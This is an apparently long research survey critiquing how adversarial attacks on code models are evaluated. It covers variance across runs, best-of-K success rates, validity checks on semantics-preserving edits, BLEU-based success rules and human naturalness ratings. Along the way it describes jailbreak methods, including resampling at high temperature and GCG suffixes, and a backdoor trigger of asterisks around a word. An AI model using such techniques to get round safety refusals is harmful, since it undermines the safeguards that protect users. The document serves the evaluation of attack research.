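Zhou and colleagues write that they redrew ACCENT's candidate names "several times" and that ACCENT consistently beat the baselines. They give neither the number of draws nor the spread of the results. It is also unclear what they redrew, because their method section says that ACCENT takes the five nearest names, which involves no random draw, although the attack does rename single-letter variables to random letters.

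They also compared ACCENT with MHM in 20 settings. In each setting, they drew 100 snippets five times and tested whether ACCENT lowered the summary scores more. The result was significant in 15 of the 20 tests. The five repeats differ in which snippets they contain and involve no retraining, so they mostly measure sampling error from the choice of programs.

Some attacks must themselves be trained, which adds another source of randomness. Pasini and colleagues trained ten agents per web-script detector for this reason, but reported only the average escape rates. An average near 100% limits how low any single agent's rate can be. The ten agents for one detector averaged 99.73%, so none of them can be below 97.3%. For another detector the average was 98.25%, so one agent could be as low as 82.5%. When Pasini and colleagues added a validity check to the agents' training, the averages fell by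 0.5 to 2.4 points. Without the ten individual results, a reader cannot tell whether falls that small exceed the variation between agents.

Štorek and colleagues report the most detail. Besides the retrained classifiers, they attacked six open code generators, using five attack seeds per model and leaving the model itself unchanged. On two sets of Python programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the standard deviations ranged from 0.2 to 1.9 points. On CWEval, a security benchmark, the standard deviation reached 9.3 points, mostly because CWEval has fewer programs. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B's results on CWEval are consistent with a test on only nine attacked programs, where one program changes the result by 11 points.

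Five full runs on hosted models were too expensive, so Štorek and colleagues ran the attack once on every problem and five times on random subsets of 15 problems.

| Hosted model | Problems | One full run | Five small runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | HumanEval+ | 92.00% | 91.78% ± 4.62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | MBPP+ | 98.42% | 94.29% ± 7.82 |
| GPT-4.1 | HumanEval+ | 81.82% | 76.40% ± 8.09 |
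| GPT-4.1 | MBPP+ | 40.69% | 45.27% ± 3.54 |

The spread of the small runs is not the uncertainty of the full run. GPT-4.1 solved about 80% of the HumanEval+ problems before the attack, so a small run attacked about 12 programs and the full run 132. If the spread comes from attack luck, it shrinks with the square root of the number of programs, and 8.09 points becomes

8.09 × √(12 / 132) = 2.4 points

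That is only slightly more than the spread for the open models. The small runs also give coarse measurements. Five runs on seven programs would produce exactly Claude's 94.29% ± 7.82 if the attack succeeded on all seven programs in three runs and on six in the other two.

It is unclear from the paper whether all five runs used the same 15 problems. If each run drew new ones, the spread across runs also includes sampling error. Either way, the spread combines the attack's random choices with any randomness in the hosted model. To measure the model's randomness separately, researchers would have to send identical prompts repeatedly and count how often the outcome changes.

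### Repeating until something works

Repeated runs can serve two purposes. Researchers may want to know how much the success rate varies, in which case they report every run and the average. Or they may want to know how often an attacker succeeds when allowed several attempts, and then one success in any run is enough. Here is an invented case with ten programs and three runs:

| Run | Programs broken | Success rate |
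|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 40% |
| 2 | A, B, E, F | 40% |
| 3 | A, C, E, G | 40% |
| At least one run | A, B, C, D, E, F, G | 70% |

The attack success rate is 40% for an attacker with one attempt and 70% for an attacker with three. Both figures are correct, but only the first can be compared with another attack's single-run rate. The standard deviation of the success rate between runs is zero, even though program A was the only program on which the attack succeeded every time, so a stable success rate can hide unstable results for individual programs.

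The same log also gives the rate for two attempts. The four programs that broke in at least two of the three runs broke at least once in every possible pair of runs. D, F and G each broke in only one run, which is in two of the three pairs. The rate is therefore (4 + 3 × 2/3) / 10 = 60%.

More generally, suppose each attempt on a program succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is

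1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.01, the probability that at least one of K = 392 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98. An attack that works in 1% of attempts therefore appears to work 98% of the time if one success in 392 attempts is enough to count.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) critiques a published comparison of jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a chat model to comply with requests it should refuse. The paper introducing a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation reported a success rate of 0.89 against Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from 2023, compared with 0.31 for an earlier attack, GCG, and concluded that the new method was more effective.

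Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model samples its answer. It sampled eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 answers per request. A scoring model then picked the most promising answer, and the attack counted as successful if a separate judge accepted it. GCG adds a suffix to the request and improves it over 500 steps, but the comparison used only the final suffix and one answer. The comparison therefore estimated something close to a best-of-392 success rate for Generation Exploitation but a one-shot rate for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would count GCG as successful if any of 392 suffixes from its 500 steps worked.

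They claim only that comparing 0.89 with 0.31 cannot show which attack is better, not that GCG is. A larger sample of requests would not help, because it would estimate the same two mismatched quantities more precisely.

To find out whether the sampling settings mattered, they collected 49 answers to each of 100 requests under each of the 49 settings, using two Llama 2 models. The one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate rose with temperature because many requests that had almost never succeeded began to succeed occasionally. Others succeeded less often, so the average hardly moved.

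Two extreme cases show why the one-shot rate does not determine the best-of-K rate. If 20% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, both the one-shot and the best-of-49 rates are 20%. If every request succeeds 20% of the time, the one-shot rate is still 20% but the best-of-49 rate is practically 100%.

Resampling the unmodified input is a strong baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 unmodified requests from a large comparison of 17 jailbreaks and drew 50 answers to each from Llama 2 7B Chat at temperature 2.0. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the earlier comparison, which also allowed about 50 attempts, the best jailbreak reached 88% and most others were below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the five-point gap is only approximate. Any attack that reports a best-of-K success rate should beat the rate from K attempts with the unmodified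 input.

The same control would be useful for code generators. When Štorek and colleagues raised the temperature of Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B from 0 to 1.0, their attack's success rate on HumanEval+ rose from 50.63% to 99.56%, and the average number of queries fell from 492 to 70. They conclude that higher temperatures make the model easier to attack. However, each query at temperature 1.0 also gives the model a new chance to make an ordinary mistake. If the model fails an unedited problem 5% of the time, it has a 97% chance of failing at least once in 70 attempts. Their temperature test does not include 70 attempts with unedited code, so it cannot separate the effect of renaming from the effect of resampling.

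Researchers can also run the model again several times on each adversarial example the search finds. If the model fails in 19 of 20 new runs, the edit to the program matters. If it fails in only one, the search probably stopped on a chance failure.

A best-of-K rate is the right measure when real attackers can retry easily and recognise success. Papers that report it should state K and count the queries from all K attempts. Selecting the best seed after seeing the results is harder to defend. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that the best model from many seeds scored substantially higher than the expected score of a single training run. If attack results are normally distributed, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With ALERT's standard deviation of six points on retrained CodeBERT models, reporting the best run would add about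 seven points.

### How many runs are worth paying for

Which steps need repeating depends on what the claim covers. If it concerns one particular model, such as a published checkpoint or a hosted product on a given date, only the attack needs repeating, not the training. With several hundred programs, three to five runs are usually enough, because random variation in the attack already has little effect on the overall result. If more test programs are available, it is better to use the queries on those than to attack the same programs again. Repeated runs reduce only the random variation from the attack, whereas new programs also reduce sampling error.

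If the claim concerns a kind of model, for example CodeBERT fine-tuned for clone detection, the victims need repeating. Take σ_V = 5.8 and σ_A = 2.1 points, the estimates for ALERT above:

| Design | Standard deviation of the average success rate | Standard error suggested by the runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 victim, 3 attack runs | 5.9 points | 1.2 points |
| 1 victim, 10 attack runs | 5.8 points | 0.7 points |
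| 3 victims, 1 attack run each | 3.6 points | 3.6 points |
| 5 victims, 1 attack run each | 2.8 points | 2.8 points |
| 5 victims, 2 attack runs each | 2.7 points | 2.7 points |

Running an attack ten times on one victim model is hardly better than running it three times, and it makes the result look more certain than it is. Running it once on each of five victims halves the real uncertainty. A second run on each victim adds almost no precision, but it lets researchers estimate the variation between victims (σ_V) separately from the variation between attack runs (σ_A).

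Training five victim models is practical when the models are small. Štorek and colleagues used 17.22 GPU-days to fine-tune 30 models, a count inferred from their study design, which is about 14 hours per model on a consumer graphics card. For a large model, the budget may allow only one victim, and the claim should then be limited to that victim.

Researchers should report the standard deviation between runs, the number of runs, and what changed between them. "Mean ± 1.2 over three runs" is ambiguous because the 1.2 could be a standard deviation or a standard error, and the victim model may have been retrained for each run or kept the same. A range from lowest to highest is harder to compare between papers because it tends to widen as runs are added.

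A standard deviation from a few runs is uncertain. If the results follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about half to six times the estimate with three runs, and from 0.6 to 2.9 times with five. With so few runs, it is better to report every result. The 95% confidence interval for the average is also wider with fewer runs. For ALERT's 19.32% ± 6.15 over five CodeBERT victims, it is about ±7.6 points, and with three victims and the same spread it would be about ±15.

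Pairing helps with victims as it does with programs, so researchers comparing two attacks should run both on each victim and report the mean and standard deviation of the differences. In vulnerability detection on CodeBERT, ALERT's average was 5.9 points above MHM's. Treating the two sets of five results as independent gives this difference a standard error of 4.9 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The five paired differences might show whether it is, but the published means and standard deviations are not enough to calculate them.

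## Checking that a counted success is real

Averaging over repeated runs reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct a mistake in the rule for counting successes. An attack on a program succeeds only if the edit leaves the program's meaning unchanged and the victim model's new answer is wrong. If researchers check either condition badly, the attack success rate (ASR) will be off by a similar amount in every run.

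### An audit of "semantics-preserving" edits

Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, collected 28 publications that use code transformations meant to preserve meaning. The papers contain 94 different transformations, and 19 of them share their code. To edit Devign's C functions, Hort and colleagues kept only repositories that handle C or C++ and contain more than one transformation. This left four repositories with 39 usable transformations. They applied each one to Devign functions and read up to 20 of the results, stopping early if they found an error. For 23 of the 39 transformations, at least one edited function did not preserve the original's meaning.

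One of the faulty edits moves the declaration of a loop variable into the loop. A minimal case looks like this:

```c
/* before */
int i;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) total += a[i];
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) total -= b[i];

/* after */
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) total += a[i];
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) total -= b[i];
```

After the edit, `i` exists only inside the first loop. The second loop refers to an undeclared variable, and the function no longer compiles.

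Hort and colleagues attribute the difficulties to the change of setting. The original developers worked with other datasets and had not encountered some edge cases. For example, Devign functions can contain assembly code, which one repository's renaming code did not handle. Other edits, such as adding imports, apply to whole files and do not work on single functions.

The audit's 59% is the share of transformations that failed, not the share of published adversarial examples that are invalid. One bad result in 20 was enough to fail a transformation. If every transformation broke only 4.4% of the functions it edited, each would still have a 1 − 0.956^20 = 59% chance of failing. The selection was also narrow. Hort and colleagues dropped repositories with a single transformation, which excluded the code of MHM and ALERT. Passing the audit is weak evidence too, because a transformation with no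 errors in 20 functions could still break up to 14% of the functions it edits (the 95% upper limit).

The 16 transformations that passed changed the predictions of two vulnerability detectors, VulBERTa and PLBART, in 49% of cases. This figure is suspiciously high. Two unrelated sets of yes-or-no answers would also disagree about half the time, and majority votes over the edited versions were only 48–51% accurate. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2023) tested six models, including these two, on the same dataset with similar edits, and accuracy fell by an average of only 2.5 percentage points. The two groups may have prepared the edited code differently, so the 49% needs an explanation before anyone uses it to measure how easily valid edits fool these models.

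Researchers also disagree about what an edit must preserve. Risse and Böhme, whose repository is one of the four in the audit, require only that the edit does not change whether the function contains a vulnerability. One of their edits reorders a function's parameters. Existing callers would then pass arguments in the wrong order, so the edit fails the stricter requirement of identical behaviour, but a buffer overflow inside the function would normally remain. The looser definition is reasonable for a vulnerability detector, because the right answer stays the same, but it would not be enough for a task that depends on what the function computes.

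### Why invalid variants collect among the successes

An attack tries many variants of a program and keeps one that makes the model err. Invalid variants may well produce apparent errors more often than valid ones, in which case they will be over-represented among the successes. If an edit accidentally removes a vulnerability, for example, the right answer changes, and a model that correctly changes its prediction will appear to have been fooled. Broken code may also cause errors because it looks unlike anything in the model's training data.

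Suppose an attack tests 8,000 variants of 1,000 programs and stops on each program at the first success:

| | Variants tested | Variants that change the model's answer | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 7,600 | 320 | 4.2% |
| Invalid | 400 | 80 | 20.0% |
| All | 8,000 | 400 | 5.0% |

Only 5% of the variants are invalid, but they account for 80 of the 400 successes, or 20%. The correction has to use the second figure:

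corrected ASR = raw ASR × (1 − share of successes that are invalid)

The raw ASR is 400/1,000 = 40%, and the corrected ASR is 0.40 × 0.80 = 32%. Using the 5% instead would give 38%. This difference can change a ranking. Another attack with a raw ASR of 35%, of whose successes 3% are invalid, has a corrected ASR of 34%, which is above 32% but below 38%.

The 32% may be too low, because the attack stopped at an invalid variant on 80 programs and might have found a valid one on some of them if it had continued. With a perfect validity check inside the search, the ASR would be between 32% and 40%.

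Researchers who check only a sample should draw it from the attacks counted as successes. If they read 100 of these and find 20 invalid, the 95% interval for the invalid share is about 13% to 29%. A reported attack success rate of 40% would then be corrected to between 28% and 35%.

Zhou and colleagues calculate the success rate by multiplying the relative fall in BLEU by the share of variants that compile. For a baseline that renames identifiers at random, BLEU fell by 31.38% on one Java model and 30.82% of the variants compiled, which gives a success rate of 9.67%. This calculation is right only if variants that fail to compile lower the score by the same amount, on average, as those that compile.

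### What each check can catch

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Broken grammar | Undeclared names, type errors, changed behaviour |
| Compiling | Undeclared names and type errors as well | Changed behaviour in code that compiles |
| Running tests | Different results on the inputs tried | Different results on other inputs |
| Static rules for each kind of edit | Known ways for that edit to go wrong | Cases the rules do not cover |
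| Formal proof of equivalence | Any difference within the formal model of the language | Nothing within that model, but it often fails to confirm valid edits |

The faulty loop edit above passes a parser because every line is grammatical, but a compiler rejects it. A renaming can pass both checks and still change the result. In this example, `limit` is a global variable that the original function reads:

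```c
int too_long(int n)     { return n > limit; }      /* before */
int too_long(int limit) { return limit > limit; }  /* after  */
```

The second version compiles and always returns 0. A candidate pool that excludes only the names a function declares would allow this replacement, because the function uses `limit` without declaring it. A similar error appears in Zhou and colleagues' illustration of a renaming, which turns `int A=1; A++;` into `int B=1; B=B++;`. This is presumably a misprint, but in Java the new code would compile and leave the variable at 1 instead of 2.

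*NatGVD* (2025) attacks vulnerability detectors that represent code as a graph. All its variants of the Devign functions compiled with Clang, a C compiler. Two of the researchers also compared 100 edited files with the originals and found them all equivalent. If the 100 were a random sample of all the variants, the error rate could still be as high as 3%. Checking a sample of only the successful variants would show more directly how accurate the attack success rate is.

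Running the original and the edited program on the same test inputs is a common check, according to *Auto-SPT* (2025), which automates such edits. But as *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) points out, passing tests shows equal behaviour only on the inputs tried. Suppose an edit changes `<` to `<=` in a length check. The two programs then differ only when the length equals the limit, and a test suite may never try that case, even though it may matter most for a security task.

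Many benchmark functions cannot be run on their own. A function cut out of FFmpeg or Qemu may use types, macros and global variables from elsewhere in the project, and it may expect a pointer to a large structure that other code has filled in. Researchers can write stand-ins for the missing parts, but the test then depends on how closely the stand-ins match the real code. Otherwise, they have to put the edited function back into its original project and build all of it.

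In the vulnerability detection part of their evaluation, Duan and colleagues checked whether edited functions still behaved like the originals. They put each edited function back into its complete source file from Juliet and ran the original and edited versions under the same conditions, using only test cases on which three runs of the original gave a consistent result. An edited vulnerable function passed if it produced the same kind of runtime failure as the original, and an edited benign function passed if it finished normally with the same output. Among the programs they could check, 98.39% to 98.78% of the final variants passed, depending on the victim model. Counting only successes that passed lowered the attack success rate against CodeBERT from 98.82% to 97.57%.

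In this case the correction was small, at 1.25 points. However, a vulnerable function passes the test if it fails in the same way as before, even if the edit changed other results. Duan and colleagues had no such test for clone detection or summarization, and relied instead on static checks, human ratings, and the similarity of the two programs' embeddings (the numerical representations a model computes for them). Embedding similarity is poor evidence of equal behaviour, since changing `<` to `<=` can alter what a program does while hardly altering its text.

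Duan and colleagues use separate static checks for each kind of edit, and count a variant as a success only if it passes every rule that applies. Inserted code may not assign to existing variables, call functions or jump elsewhere. Reordering must keep the same statements, and any statement that visibly uses another's result must stay after it. A renaming must be consistent and must not collide with another name, which should rule out the `limit` error where the checker can see that name. Renamings passed in 99.58% of cases. Rewritten control structures passed in 92.64%, failed in 1.83%, and could not be decided by the checker in the remaining 5.53%.

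Even careful rules for swapping statements can miss an interaction between them. In `a = read_byte(s); b = read_byte(s);`, each call returns the next byte of a file. Neither statement uses a variable that the other assigns, so a rule based only on assignments would allow swapping them, but that would exchange the values of `a` and `b`.

Checking the source code also does not verify the input that the victim model receives after preprocessing, which was the weak point in the web-script replication.

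### Proving equivalence

No program can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. *SCRBench* (2026), a benchmark on reasoning about code changes, describes formal methods as typically sound but incomplete. Their proofs can be trusted, but the methods cannot prove every true equivalence, and they work poorly when the two programs look very different.

Checking that two programs are equivalent is easier in attack evaluations because the researchers know which edit they made. If the edit only renames things, a tool can link every name to its declaration and check that the two programs differ only by a one-to-one exchange of names. This check needs no test inputs, but it does need the definitions of any macros and global names. Hort and colleagues call for a shared library of transformations that comes with proofs of correctness.

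Structural rewrites by language models are harder to check, but recent models may help. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) asked five models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Opus-5.5, to prove that pairs of programs are equivalent. A proof splits the two programs into matching fragments and states which relations between their variables hold before and after each fragment. Software then checks each claim and whether the claims fit together.

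On 200 pairs of equivalent programs, the software accepted 56.4% of the models' proofs at the first attempt and 80% after the models revised them using its feedback. The two strongest models exceeded 97%. The programs were in two small languages that Wang, Miltner and Chen designed for the study, so the rates may not hold for C functions with missing definitions.

Without the checker, the models' arguments were less reliable. One pair of programs was a loop that draws a row of pixels and an optimised version of it. Opus-5.5 correctly called the two equivalent, but its argument relied on two variables having the same values in both programs at the start of each pass through the outer loop. Those variables can differ between pixels, because one program has already reset them and the other has not. Across the study, models also accepted 27 of 411 claims that an automatic solver refuted.

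A language model on its own may not reliably judge whether two programs are equivalent. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* calls the reliability of such judges an open question. *SCRBench* cites earlier work in which models often failed to recognise that a program was equivalent to the original after simple compiler-style rewrites. A judge with this weakness would reject valid adversarial examples, and it may make the same mistakes as the model under attack.

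### When a summary scores 0

For classification, researchers check the second condition, that the model's answer is wrong, by comparing the prediction with a label. The label may also be wrong, as the audits of Devign found. When Risse and Böhme themselves checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable, they could confirm a vulnerability in only 68.

Summarization has no label, and Du and colleagues follow Zeng and colleagues in counting a success when the new summary's BLEU-4 score against the developer's description is 0. For n from 1 to 4, let pₙ be the share of the summary's n-word sequences that also occur in the description. In the formula that *Out of the BLEU* (2022) gives, with the standard equal weights,

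BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a penalty for summaries shorter than the description and equals 1 otherwise. The formula multiplies the four shares, so the score is 0 whenever the two texts have no sequence of four consecutive words in common. *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (2021) notes that this happens often with short texts.

Many implementations use smoothing to avoid these zeros. *Utilization of Pre-trained Language Model for Adapter-based Knowledge Transfer in Software Engineering* (2023), for example, adds a small constant to the numerator and denominator of each fraction. Here are three possible summaries of the `buffer_empty` function, scored from 0 to 100 against the description "returns true if the buffer is empty". The smoothed version adds 1 to the counts for sequences of two or more words.

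| Summary | Correct? | BLEU-4 | Smoothed BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| returns true if a buffer is empty | Yes | 0 | 50 |
| checks whether the buffer contains no data | Yes | 0 | 23 |
| returns true if the buffer is full | No | 81 | 84 |

The first summary differs from the description by one harmless word, but that word is the fourth of seven, so every four-word sequence contains it and the score is 0. The third summary means the opposite of the truth and scores 81. The unsmoothed rule therefore counts an attack as successful if it changes "the" to "a", but not if it changes "empty" to "full".

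The papers also interpret a score of 0 differently. Du and colleagues take it to mean that the summary "does not match the reference summary at all". That would be true with the smoothing in the table, where a score of 0 requires that the texts share no words. Duan and colleagues describe the same criterion as a loss of four-word overlap, which is a much weaker condition. Papers that use this rule need to state the smoothing method, because the success rate can depend heavily on it.

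The search makes the problem worse because an attack that minimizes BLEU will select a variant whose summary is a correct paraphrase if that summary shares fewer words with the reference description than the other candidates' summaries do. Invalid variants accumulate among the successes through the same kind of selection.

Attacks seem to cause real damage to code summaries. In Zhou and colleagues' 2021 experiments, renaming up to two identifiers lowered a Transformer model's BLEU score on Java from 44.58 to 13.23. Its METEOR score fell by a similar proportion, from 26.43 to 8.08. METEOR also gives credit for matching word stems and synonyms, according to *Label Smoothing Improves Neural Source Code Summarization* (2023), so simple changes of wording are unlikely to explain the whole fall. But that paper reports that BLEU correlates poorly with human judgements of code comments. To find out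 how many counted successes are real, researchers would need people to compare a sample of the summaries with the code.

### Are generation tasks less robust?

Across five attacks and three models, Du and colleagues report an average attack success rate (ASR) of 52.25% for summarization, 24.39% for clone detection and 22.62% for vulnerability detection. They conclude that models are less robust on generation tasks than on classification tasks.

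The three rates do not measure the same event. In classification, a success means the model changed from the right label to the wrong one. In summarization, it means word overlap fell below a threshold, and a different threshold would give a different rate. For the summarization rate to drop from 52.25% to 24.39%, 53% of the successes would have to be harmless paraphrases. That is a lot, but the rule also misses damaged summaries that still share four words with the description, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

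The models were also much worse at summarization before any attack. CodeBERT averaged a BLEU-4 score of 18.75 on unedited code, compared with 98.70% accuracy in vulnerability detection. Du and colleagues skip programs that the model "classified incorrectly", which leaves unclear how they treated programs whose summaries already scored 0. If these programs stayed in the test, they would count as immediate successes. The five attacks averaged 366 queries per program for summarization, against 1,079 for clone detection and 1,182 for vulnerability detection. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to weak robustness, but an easy success rule would also reduce the number of queries.

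Summarization also depends on names more than the other two tasks do. When MHM could replace only one identifier, either the method's name or a parameter, it succeeded on 61.32% of the summarization examples and about 11% of the examples in each of the other tasks. When the identifier was in another position, such as a `return` or `if` statement, it succeeded on 23–27% of the summarization examples. A method's name is often a short summary of the method. Replacing `buffer_empty` with a random name removes information that a human reader would also use, so some change in the summary is reasonable.

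An attack's effect can vary as much between summarization models as between tasks. In Zhou and colleagues' Java experiments, the same attack lowered one model's BLEU score by 79% but lowered the score of Rencos, which looks up similar code before writing a summary, by less than 8%.

Duan and colleagues' results reverse part of the order. Their attack succeeded on 98.54% of programs in vulnerability detection, 73.51% in summarization and 35.50% in clone detection, averaged over three models. Their vulnerability detectors were only about 64% accurate on unedited code, while Du and colleagues' were at least 97% accurate. The order therefore seems to depend at least as much on the dataset and the success rule as on whether a model produces a label or a sentence.

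## Who judges whether the changed code looks natural

An edit can preserve a program's behaviour and still look absurd, such as renaming `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. Yang and colleagues argue that adversarial examples should also look natural, because people usually read code before accepting it. They cite a study of the Eclipse and Mozilla projects in which reviewers rejected 21.7% of patches for bad names or broken coding conventions.

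The argument for requiring natural-looking changes fails if no person reads the code. In that case, a benchmark that excludes nonsense names makes an automatic scanner look safer than it is. Such names are not always a sign of an attack, because ordinary tools for compressing or obfuscating code produce them too.

Naturalness can matter even when nobody reads the code, if the aim is to predict ordinary failures rather than to resist an attacker. Du and colleagues suggest that MHM succeeds so often because its odd names make programs unlike the model's training data. A failure on such a program is weak evidence of how the model handles the renamings that developers make. Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had the same concern about models that fix bugs. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, they found that only 52.4% of the edited programs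 that exposed a lack of robustness had natural edits. Training a model to withstand the unnatural edits may address failures that its users never encounter.

### The human studies

Yang and colleagues had four raters judge how natural ALERT's variable names look. They chose 100 short C functions that ALERT, MHM and MHM-NS (MHM restricted to ALERT's candidate names) had all attacked successfully. The raters saw each original beside an edited version and scored from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed with the statement "The new variable name looks natural and preserves the original meaning". ALERT averaged 3.95, well above MHM, whose average is given as 2.18 in the paper's introduction and 1.86 in its results section.

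Tian and colleagues copied this design for CODA. They ran three attacks on ten programs for each of 15 combinations of task and model, which gave 450 pairs. CODA and ALERT both averaged about 4.50, and CARROT averaged 2.94.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, tested whether people notice a related threat, the backdoor attack. The attacker poisons a model's training data so that the model misbehaves whenever a prompt contains a certain trigger. SABER's trigger is a pair of asterisks around an important word. One rival method inserts the token "bb" once, and another inserts it three times. Three graduate students marked each prompt as poisoned or not. They caught 3.17% of SABER's prompts, 85.71% of those with one "bb" and all of those with three.

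| Study | Raters | How recruited | Did raters know the method? | Changes highlighted | Agreement statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 4 non-authors with a computing degree and at least 4 years of programming | Not described | No | Yes | None |
| Tian and colleagues | 4 non-authors with a computing degree and at least 5 years of programming | Not described | No | Yes | None |
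| Jin and colleagues | 3 graduate students proficient in Python | Not described | They knew about backdoors in general, but not these methods | Not described | None |

Hiding the attack's name is good practice, but other parts of these designs make the scores hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues' statement covers both naturalness and meaning. The name `queue` looks natural in the buffer function but changes the meaning, so a rater could reasonably give it a 2 or a 4. Showing the original also makes the task unlike code review, where a reviewer who has never seen `buffer` has no reason to object to `queue`.

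The choice of functions probably favours the attacks. Yang and colleagues used only functions of up to 200 tokens on which all three attacks had succeeded. These may be easy targets that need few changes, and the ratings may not hold for long programs in which ALERT had to rename many variables.

Jin and colleagues describe no unpoisoned prompts among those the students judged. A student could get a detection rate of 0% by marking nothing as poisoned, or 100% by marking everything. Without the false-alarm rate on clean prompts, the 3.17% detection rate could mean either that the trigger was well hidden or that the students did not find asterisks suspicious. There may be no difference between the two when a trigger imitates ordinary emphasis, but a clean control would show whether asterisks raise any suspicion.

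They also report that the students took longer on SABER's prompts, averaging 21 minutes against 13.67 and 9.67 for the other two methods, and that a rank-sum test gave p < 0.01. With three completion times per method, an exact two-sided rank-sum test cannot give a p-value below 0.10. Either the test used more detailed data, such as times for single prompts, or the reported p-value is wrong.

Two other studies show how much the questions matter. *Assessing and Improving Syntactic Adversarial Robustness of Pre-trained Models for Code Translation* (2023) had five graduate students rate 159 pairs separately for informativeness and readability. It randomised the order and limited each student to 50 snippets per half day. *NatGVD* showed ten participants its own edits and asked whether they seemed natural. All ten said yes, but the study included no rival method or deliberately ugly example, so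 it is unclear whether they would have called any edit unnatural. A further question was more revealing, as four of the ten said they would not themselves split a condition or turn a `while` loop into a `for` loop the way *NatGVD* does.

That answer casts doubt on CODA's approach of making structural edits first, on the assumption that they do not affect naturalness. Le-Cong and colleagues had ten developers judge 1,178 edits. The developers rated 58.8% natural and 19.3% unnatural, but they rated 62.4% of the edits to statements unnatural.

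### What a panel of four can show

A rater's average score for an attack has several parts:

average score = quality of the attack + strictness of the rater + the rater's taste for that attack + noise

Adding snippets reduces only the noise. If strictness varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of four raters has a standard error of at least

0.5 / √4 = 0.25

whether they rate 100 snippets or 10,000. Yang and colleagues used a sample-size calculator to choose 100 of 196 eligible functions and call the sample statistically representative. It may represent the functions, but the calculation has no bearing on how well four people represent developers.

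ALERT may have scored 3.95 with one panel and about 4.50 with the other because one panel was stricter. The difference between the mean scores of two independent panels of four has a standard error of 0.25 × √2 = 0.35, so a gap of 0.55 or more would arise by chance about one time in eight. The panels also rated different code, as Tian and colleagues used five tasks and several languages. Researchers therefore should not compare a new attack's score with one from an earlier paper's panel.

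Comparisons within a panel are safer because a rater's strictness cancels out when one attack's score is subtracted from another's. If a strict rater gives ALERT 3.4 and MHM 1.6, and a lenient one gives them 4.4 and 2.6, both put the gap at 1.8 points. Raters' tastes can still change the gap, since one may most dislike meaningless names while another is bothered more by plausible names that mislead. Suppose the gap varies from rater to rater with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. With four raters, the standard error of the average gap is 0.2, and the 95% interval is about ±0.64 points because the standard deviation must be estimated from only four values.

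ALERT's lead over MHM, at least 1.77 points, is much larger than that. The tie between CODA and ALERT is less informative, since a real difference of half a point could easily go unnoticed. Unanimity among four raters is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because if each rater were equally likely to prefer either attack, all four would prefer the same one in one case out of eight. With six raters, this would happen in one case out of 32.

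The composition of the panel is a separate problem, which adding more raters of the same kind does not fix. Claims about code review concern people who review code for a living, but several of these panels consisted of students, who may know fewer conventions and notice less, or may take a rating task more literally. *NatGVD*'s panel included four people who had worked as professional developers, but everyone called the edits natural, so the answers cannot reveal any difference between the groups. Recruiting both students and professionals and reporting their scores separately would test whether professional experience matters for this task.

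### How to read an agreement statistic

The percentage of cases on which two raters agree can be misleading, because raters who mostly give the same answer will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Here is an invented result for 100 edited programs:

| | Rater B: natural | Rater B: unnatural | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: natural | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Rater A: unnatural | 10 | 10 | 20 |
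| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The raters agree on 80 programs. If each had called 80% natural at random, they would have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

If each rater had called half of the programs natural, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60. Fleiss's kappa extends this to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha can also account for the distance between ratings, so a 4 against a 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

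Le-Cong and colleagues report a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32, although their abstract describes "strong agreement". That value would be only "fair" on the scale that *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) uses for alpha, where 0.21–0.40 is "fair" and 0.61–0.80 is "substantial". Part of the difficulty is that the word "naturalness" is unclear. Three of the four senior developers whom Le-Cong and colleagues interviewed to set the rating criteria were unsure what it meant.

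In Duan and colleagues' study, twelve people each rated all 330 pairs, with an alpha of 0.679. This is the largest panel among these naturalness studies, and it shows that substantial agreement is possible. The 2025 study of model judges found agreement in a similar range when people rated code summaries. Alpha was 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python on whether a summary had the right content, but only 0.62 and 0.56 on fluency and understandability, which are closer to naturalness.

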